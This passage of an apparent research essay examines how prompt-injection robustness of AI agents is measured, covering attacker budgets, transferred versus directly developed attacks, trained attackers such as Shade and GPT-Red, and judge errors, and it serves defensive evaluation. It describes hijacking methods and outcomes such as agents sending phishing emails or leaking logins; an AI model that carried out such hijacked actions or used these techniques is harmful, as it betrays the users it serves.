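An attacker can refine an injection on a private copy of the agent without the victim noticing. Each attempt on the victim's own agent risks detection, because it exposes suspicious text to the agent and perhaps to the victim.

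### Reading a success curve

A graph of the success rate against the attacker's budget is more informative than any single point on it. When the budget consists of repeated tries, the slope has a simple meaning. The gain from one more try after k tries is

average of p × (1 − p)^k over all cases

Allowing one more try after k tries raises the measured success rate by the share of cases in which the attack first succeeds on try k + 1. The curve of success rate against number of tries therefore starts with a slope equal to the average of p, the chance that a single try succeeds in a given case. It flattens because the attack has already succeeded in most of the easier cases. On Opus 4.5, each additional try added an average of about 3.2 percentage points between the first and the tenth, and about 0.3 points between the tenth and the hundredth.

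If the success rate is still rising steeply with the number of tries when the test stops, the final figure depends more on when the tester stopped than on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results from a newer version of Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The underlying data are five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Multiplying this by 10 and 15 gives almost exactly the reported figures, so the success rate rises almost in a straight line. The rates are very low, but they do not show where the curve would level off.

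A flat curve shows that more effort of the same kind achieves little, but a different kind of effort may still work. Yin and colleagues' attacker, for example, hijacked GPT-5.6 Luna only after training on an easier model. Researchers would therefore need separate curves for tries, computation and different attacking models, or at least a single curve for the best combination they can run.

### Two models tested on attacks made for others

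Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from Gray Swan's benchmark in September 2026. The benchmark's attacks come from competitions in early 2026, before the models in this table were released. The Shade rows are from a separate test of coding agents.

| Test | Model | Tries per scenario | Safeguards specific to hijacking | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
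| 1,810 fixed attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | Safeguards on, type not specified | 8.5% |
| Shade, a trained attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | Off | 31 of 40 |
| Shade, a trained attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | On | 18 of 40 |

The figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also gives 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

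The fixed attacks amount to a demanding transfer test. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on many models, so their failure is much better evidence of robustness than the failure of attacks that rarely transfer. The benchmark's version also matters. The published success rate for 15 tries rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier figures probably came from a smaller set of similar attacks. Anthropic's version gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, but its safeguards changed too, so new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

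Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on the benchmark if competitors attacked them directly, because many of the attacks were made for those models. It therefore leaves them out of its results. This makes the comparison fairer to them, but every remaining score is for a model nobody had targeted. The omitted scores were probably closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

Filters meant to stop misuse in cybersecurity and biology sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and about half of its coding runs, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects that model. This probably did not distort the result much, since the attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models.

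### An attacker trained on older Claude models

Gray Swan's Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human experts. For the tests in Anthropic's card, Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then ran it on newer ones in the same scenarios. Without the safeguards that look for injections, the results were:

| Model, with reasoning on | Fixed attacks, success within 15 tries | Shade, success per attempt | Shade, scenarios broken in 200 attempts |
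|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the safest of the three under the fixed attacks, but Shade hijacked it more than three times as often as it hijacked Opus 5. The fixed attacks also cover computer use and ordinary tools, but this does not explain the reversal, because in coding alone they succeeded on Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 tries. The coding scenarios in the two tests may differ in difficulty, but a single attempt by Shade was far more likely to succeed than 15 fixed attacks.

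Shade did much worse on Claude Sonnet 5, where it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and broke seven scenarios. Sonnet 5 may be more robust than the larger Claude models. But Gray Swan did not retrain Shade for each new target, so the success rate may also be lower because Sonnet 5 differs more from the older models Shade trained on. Training Shade on Sonnet 5 for as long as on the older models would help to decide between these explanations.

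Safeguards also appear less effective when an attacker can try many times than when the attacker tries once. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injection. On Fable 5.1, the probes cut Shade's success rate per attempt by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but reduced the number of scenarios it broke by only 42%. VentureBeat reports a similar result for the older Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

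Changes in the attacker can make models appear to get worse over time. In a coding test from February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, even with 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that the Shade attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding against the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be easier to hijack, but the attacker or the scenarios may also have improved. Running the current version of Shade on Opus 4.6 would show whether its perfect score reflected robustness.

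### A model tested by its own sparring partner

OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Judging by these rates, the three models seem about equally robust, with Luna slightly ahead.

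Other attackers found large differences between the models. In the earlier benchmark results, attackers given 15 tries hijacked Luna more than twice as often as Sol, and Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded almost four times as often on Luna as on Terra. A likely reason GPT-Red did not find such differences is that OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. A test with GPT-Red would then mostly measure how well the models had learned to resist that attacker.

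The same problem affects estimates of progress. On OpenAI's internal test, the success rate fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 tries fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If every scenario had the same chance of success on each try, those rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per try, a 3.5-fold improvement. Astra does seem considerably more robust than Sol, but Gray Swan's attacks give a better estimate of the difference.

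OpenAI handles this problem more carefully in its jailbreak tests. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that was not used in training. OpenAI also plots how often the model withstands all n adaptive attacks as n grows. For its internal hijacking test, OpenAI gives only an average per query. The same kind of curve would be at least as useful there, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt to hijack an agent.

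### Comparing DeepSeek with American models

Government comparisons of models from different countries may also depend on which models' weaknesses the attackers had studied. CAISI reports that DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Attackers could more easily get them to send phishing emails, run malware and reveal login details.

How far a higher attack success rate on DeepSeek's models reflects weaker robustness depends on where the attacks came from. Attacks developed on DeepSeek's models would make them look worse than they are relative to American models. Attacks developed on American models would have the opposite effect, so a higher success rate on DeepSeek's would be stronger evidence that its models are less robust. A public set of attacks would favor any company that had trained its models on them. The fairest method would be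 to spend the same budget developing attacks on each model. CAISI stresses that real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets.

Other results suggest that CAISI's ranking is right, wherever its attacks came from. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only on OpenAI models, yet it succeeded more than three times as often on DeepSeek-v4-flash as on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model it had not trained on. Tuning to DeepSeek therefore cannot explain its worse result. The size of the gap is less certain, because it might well change with a different attacker.

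This does not generalize to all open-weight and closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is closed and did poorly in the 2026 competition. Comparisons at equal budgets also don't account for the protection that a closed model gets from its provider's fees and monitoring.

### Should the budget have a limit?

The strongest reason for testing with a very large budget, as Nasr and colleagues did, is that a developer can otherwise choose a budget that makes its model look good. A success rate of 1% within 15 tries is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against an attacker who makes 200. Attack tools also get cheaper and people share them, so a budget that seems extravagant today may soon be ordinary. Once one person has developed an attack, everyone else can copy it without repeating the work.

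Anthropic publishes results with 200 attempts but argues for a more limited view of the threat. It calls Shade's conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be caught.

The risk of discovery can make a large difference. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

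p ÷ (p + d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is 17%, while an attacker who is never caught would eventually succeed. Detection offers less protection if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each recipient sees only one attempt, so there may be no suspicious series of failures to notice.

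For this kind of attacker, cost matters more. If developing the attack costs D, each try costs c, and a success is worth g, then the profit from n tries is

n × (p × g − c) − D

Here are some invented cases with g = $50 and c = 1 cent:

| Success per try | Development cost | Tries needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | About 2,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | About 20,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 25,000 |
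| 0.01% | $1,000 | The attack never pays |

The model would count as broken in all four rows under a test with no limit on tries. For a company that mainly worries about ordinary fraud, the last row is a great improvement on the first. But a spy who wants one particular person's files may value a success at millions, and in that case none of these differences would deter the spy much. Raising D helps less than lowering p, because attackers can share the cost of development or reuse the result on the next model.

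It makes sense to use the strongest attack anyone can mount to judge whether a defence stops hijacking, and to compare products by how fast the attack success rate rises with attacker effort. Testers can support both by publishing the success rate at each level of effort, along with how much effort the attacker put into the target itself.

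## A test that could tell robustness from difference

A transferred attack can fail for many reasons besides the target's robustness. A better test would be to rule these out one at a time and then attack the target directly.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Rerun each attack on its source | The attack only ever worked by luck |
| 2. Keep the task and the harness the same | The new harness stopped the attack |
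| 3. Run each attack several times on the target | A working attack had one unlucky run |
| 4. Use several sources, including models that are hard to hijack | The source was too weak, or too unlike the target |
| 5. Count attack ideas instead of strings | One failed idea appears hundreds of times |
| 6. Keep developing the attacks on the target, with the same budget for every model | Nobody had fitted the attacks to the target |

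The first five steps make a failed transfer easier to interpret, but only the sixth measures what an attacker trying to hijack this particular model could achieve.

### Reruns, formats and sources

For step 1, testers need fresh runs on the source, because the runs that got an attack into the collection were successes by definition. The replay rate then gives a scale for the target's results:

relative transfer = success rate on the target ÷ replay rate on the source

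The tailored GCG injections that Hofer and colleagues tested had a 1.9% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dividing that by the replay rate of 61.3% gives a relative transfer of 3%, compared with 40% on Qwen3-235B. If the replay rate had been 10%, the same 1.9% on Gemini would have meant a relative transfer of 19%, a much less marked failure to transfer.

Testers need to keep the harness the same because changing it can be enough to stop most attacks. Each model has its own chat template, so testers can try every attack as plain text, in the source model's format, and in the target's format if they know it, then count the version that works best.

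The number of runs needed in step 3 depends on what the tester wants to know. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing in a single run and a 53% chance of failing in all of six. It takes 22 runs to bring the chance of failing every time below 10%. Estimating the average success rate over hundreds of attacks takes far fewer runs of each.

The choice of sources in step 4 can change the result several-fold. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some of them defended against such attacks. On one set of small photographs, the best attack from an undefended source lowered the accuracy of defended classifiers by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 17.19 for the best attack from a defended source. Against undefended classifiers, attacks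 from undefended sources were more effective, lowering accuracy by an average of 71 points, compared with 15 to 22 for those from defended sources. A tester who does not know how the developer trained the target therefore needs both kinds of source.

It is less clear that the most robust source is the best one. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended sources and found no consistent link between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), also about image classifiers, reports that attacks made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, and best of all to other adversarially trained models. The two studies agree on that last point, the one that matters for a closed model whose developer has trained it against injections.

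The evidence for using strong models as sources is clearer for language models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best in the competition. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed jailbreaks between open-weight models and found that the largest model resisted most jailbreaks developed on the others. It recommends using larger models as sources.

### Counting ideas instead of strings

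A large collection of attacks may contain very few ideas. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, showed why this matters with two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), both of which learn by reinforcement. Each attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that had played no part in the training:

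| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Successful strings collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Success of the best new attack on the retrained model | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The bigger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, which varied the model and the training method. In the fourth, it did slightly better, 12.5% against 15.0%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are only 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The result is suggestive, but a gap of eight tasks could be partly chance.

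He and colleagues think that both attackers kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. To check this, they needed a way to count tricks:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm turns the descriptions into vectors and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to reproduce them.
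3. For a new injection, another language model grades how completely the known components explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 for a new idea to 1 for an old one.

They applied this to ChatInject attacks, which neither attacker had produced. The components from RL-Hammer's strings on Qwen3-4B scored only about 0.20 at explaining these attacks, and the score stopped rising early in the run. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine intervals. When the researchers rewarded an attacker for finding new components, its score reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation, although the scores depend on language models' judgments and the two collections may differ in other ways that affect training.

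In a transfer test, 7,000 failed strings may represent only a dozen different ideas for an attack. Removing duplicates does not help much if it catches only exact copies, as it did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. They also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, a grouping that is closer to what a tester needs.

Suppose a set has 100 attack strings. Ninety are rewordings of one trick that the target always ignores. The other ten each use a different trick, and three of them always work. The success rate is 3% per string but 27% per trick (3 of 11). An attacker who tries one string per trick would soon succeed.

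### Continuing the attack on the target

Step 6 uses the transferred attacks as starting points for new ones, as *AutoDojo* does. *AutoDojo* scores a set of existing injections on the target agent. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) then uses the scores to propose reasons why some did better, and writes a new injection. *AutoDojo* adds it to the ranking and repeats the process for six rounds. The attacker learns only how often each injection worked.

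The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number of queries, the same attacking model and the same hours of human work, and the testers fix these in advance. They should develop the attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, with fresh runs. It also makes sense to use some of the queries and hours on attacks written from scratch, since the target's weaknesses may have nothing to do with the ones the old attacks exploit.

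The test should keep the original attacks as candidates alongside the ones developed from them, since an attacker would use whichever worked better. *AutoDojo* requires its final injection to differ from every starting point, and as a result it sometimes did worse than the fixed attack it was meant to improve on.

Testers also need to separate the effect of better attacks from the effect of more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, sampling 50 highly varied answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition. A hijacking test should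 therefore give the unchanged attacks as many tries as the developed ones.

### Two models with the same transfer rate

Suppose testers replay the same attacks on two closed models, A and B, in 1,000 runs each. They then use 200 more queries per task to develop the attacks against each model, and measure the results in 1,000 fresh runs, with one try per run.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
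| Transferred attacks | 2% | 2% |
| After further development | 3% | 45% |
| Transferred rate as a share of the developed rate | 67% | 4% |

Model B was merely different from the sources. The transferred attacks missed nearly all of its many weaknesses. For model A, another 200 queries per task made little difference. The rise from 2% to 3% may be noise, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time if the runs were independent. This supports A being robust against attackers with this budget.

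This result is stronger evidence that A is robust when the attacker is better. Suppose that the same attacker, with the same budget, has a success rate below 10% on 95% of robust models but on only 20% of merely different ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, so a reader who began at even odds should be 83% confident that A is robust. If the figure for merely different models were 90% instead of 20%, the reader's confidence should rise only to 51%. *AutoDojo*'s six rounds, or any other fixed procedure, may be too weak for a given target, as Yin and colleagues' first attacker was for GPT-5.6 Luna.

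The possible outcomes are:

| Transferred attacks | Attacks developed on the target | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely work | Rarely work, though the same attacker breaks other hard models | Robust at this budget |
| Rarely work | Rarely work, and the attacker breaks little else | The test is too weak to tell |
| Rarely work | Often work | Different from the sources, but not robust |
| Often work | Often work | Vulnerable, with weaknesses like those of the sources |
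| Often work | Rarely work | Vulnerable, and something went wrong in development |

Something close to this example has happened with real defences. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack succeeded 0.0% of the time against the filter PIGuard and 2.6% against DRIFT, a defence that restricts the agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request. After six rounds of developing the attack, the rates were 28.0% and 6.4%. PIGuard had looked stronger than DRIFT against the fixed attack but proved weaker against the developed one. The fixed attack was handwritten, not transferred from another model, but like a transferred attack, it had not been fitted to the target.

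*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) found a similar split in models that search for code. The attack makes insecure code match a search better than it should. After extra training on mixed data, one version of a model resisted fixed attacks and still searched well, but it was vulnerable when the researchers used its weights to attack it directly. A version trained only for robustness withstood the direct attack too, but was much worse at searching.

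### When two success rates are comparable

Even a careful procedure can mislead if the two attack success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken violating the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

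By this standard, comparing a 2% transfer rate on one model with a 45% direct rate on another doesn't show which is safer. Direct and transferred attacks are different conditions, so testers should compare models within each condition, using the same number of tries, the same tasks and the same definition of success.

The second condition often fails because of the judge. If a judge recognises a share TPR of true successes and wrongly reports a share FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

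measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as in most transfer tests on closed models. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on each of two models, and a judge catches 90% of those successes. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.5% on one model and 4% on the other, the measured success rates will be about 2.3% and 5.7%. The second model will look more than twice as vulnerable only because its writing style or some other feature of its output causes more false alarms.

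Programs that check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money avoid much of this. Where a test needs a language model as judge, several judges may do better than one. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well model judges agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92, while a single model scored 0.53. Researchers should report error rates separately for each target, because overall accuracy can hide differences that distort a comparison.

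### Calibration on open-weight models

Direct attacks take a lot of resources, so it would be useful to know when the transfer rate alone predicts their success well enough. Testers can study this with open-weight models. For each model, they can measure how often attacks transferred from other model families succeed, and how often direct attacks succeed at a fixed budget, with and without access to the weights. They can then fit the relationship between the two rates on all families but one and check how well it predicts direct-attack success on the family left out.

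Someone who sees a 2% transfer rate on a closed model needs to know how often models with such a low rate are easy to attack directly. A high correlation across all models would not be enough to establish that. If only 2 of 20 open-weight models with similarly low rates were easy to attack directly, a low transfer rate would be a useful quick check for robustness, but if 12 were, it would be nearly worthless.

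The hijacking competition comes closest to doing this for agents, since direct attack and replay ranked its models similarly. But only four of the 13 models were open-weight, and two unrelated rankings of four models would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24.

Fenaux and colleagues measured how well their defended image classifiers withstood both direct white-box attacks and transferred ones. They used the white-box results to study which classifiers make good sources for transferred attacks, but the same data could show whether a classifier's resistance to transferred attacks predicts its resistance to direct ones.

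Earlier results suggest that whether a low transfer rate predicts robustness will depend on the kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues tested altered pictures that worked on every model when aimed at it directly but almost never transferred, so a low transfer rate for those attacks does not predict robustness. It seems more likely to do so for natural-language injections.

Calibration also has a limit that more data will not remove. The developer of a closed model may have trained it on well-known attacks, which lowers the transfer rate without necessarily making direct attacks harder. If few of the open-weight models had such training, the relationship found on them would make the closed model look safer than it is. The closed models that are hardest to attack may also have lower transfer rates than any open-weight model in the sample, so testers would have to extrapolate.

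### Controls with a known answer

Testers can first check the procedure on cases where they already know the answer. One such positive control uses the same weights with two different chat templates. Attacks written for one template will often fail on the other. If developing the attacks further brings the two success rates close together, the procedure has given the right result, which is that the templates differ only in format. If a large gap remains, either the attacker is too weak or the template provides real protection, and testers should find out which before moving on to closed models.

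*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) provides another control. It studies soft prompts, which attack a language model by adjusting the vectors it receives instead of the words. On eight open-weight models, these attacks overwhelmingly worked only on the model they were made for. A transfer test would therefore make each model look robust to the other seven's attacks, but a good procedure should show that it isn't robust once it is attacked directly.

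Testers should also run the attack without the defence under test. *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no added defence, so any defence on that model would have looked highly effective. Testers can also measure the judge's false-alarm rate by running the attack on an agent that has no tool for sending email, because any report that the agent sent one must be wrong.

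Developers can run controls that outsiders cannot, such as switching filters off, changing the template, reading token probabilities and making as many queries as they like. If attacks on model A still succeed 3% of the time in a white-box test that includes the best black-box attacks, its robustness does not depend on keeping the weights secret. Because developers have an interest in reporting a low rate, results from a trusted outsider with the same access would be more convincing. The British and American government institutes are obvious candidates.

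### Cost, publication and weak attackers

The full procedure takes much longer than replaying a list. Hofer and colleagues ran four tailored TAP searches on each of 80 task pairs, which at 0.6 hours per search comes to 192 hours per target. Four universal searches, at 2.4 hours each, would take about ten hours, and on GPT-5 universal searches succeeded about as often per run as tailored ones. Testing with people is also affordable. The competition's $40,000 in prizes comes to about $3,100 per model, though that leaves out the cost of running it.

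Testers can also save money by trying transferred attacks before searching for new ones directly against the model. If the transferred attacks often succeed, the model is vulnerable, and the direct search is only necessary for ranking it against others. The direct search matters most for models with low transfer rates and for companies that want to advertise those rates.

Publishing attacks adapted to a commercial model is riskier than publishing ones that fail on it. *AutoDojo*'s developers nevertheless released a library of injections optimised for particular models and defences, so that others can test against them. Dziemian and colleagues kept most of their attacks private but offer to run the full set on request, which seems better for attacks that still work on widely used products. Researchers can still publish the success rates, budgets and general descriptions of the ideas while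 giving the exact strings to the model's developer.

The objection that text has no equivalent of PGD is harder to answer, because a low success rate after direct attack may still reflect a poor attacker. But automated attackers are improving. With more varied training data, *PISmith* raised its average single-try success against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign from 87% to 99%. *AutoDojo* compared five attack methods on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, giving each the same number of runs. Its own method succeeded 52.4% of the time and the next best 23.1%, but another method did better against the DRIFT defense. Testers should therefore run several attackers, keep the best result for each case, and add human experts when the stakes justify it. Even if the attackers are weak, testers should not go back to transfer alone, because it usually gives the attacker even less to work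 with.

### What to disclose before citing failed transfer

Anyone who offers failed transfer as evidence of robustness should state:

- **Sources:** which models the attacks came from, how the testers developed them, and how often they worked again on those models.
- **Selection:** whether anyone removed attacks because of how they did on the target, and whether the developer trained the target on these attacks or similar ones.
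- **Variety:** the number of distinct ideas, scenarios and attack authors, alongside the number of strings.
- **Set-up:** the exact model version, harness, message format, filters and spending limits, and whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user asks for it.
- **Counting:** the number of runs per attack, the denominator of every success rate, and an upper bound where there were no successes.
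- **Judging:** who or what decided that an attack had worked, with error rates for each model.
- **Controls:** what the same procedure found on models already known to be vulnerable.
- **Direct effort:** the queries, computation, money and human hours spent on attacking the target itself, which attacking model the testers used, and the success rate at several points along the way. If nobody attacked the target directly, that belongs in the same sentence as the transfer rate.
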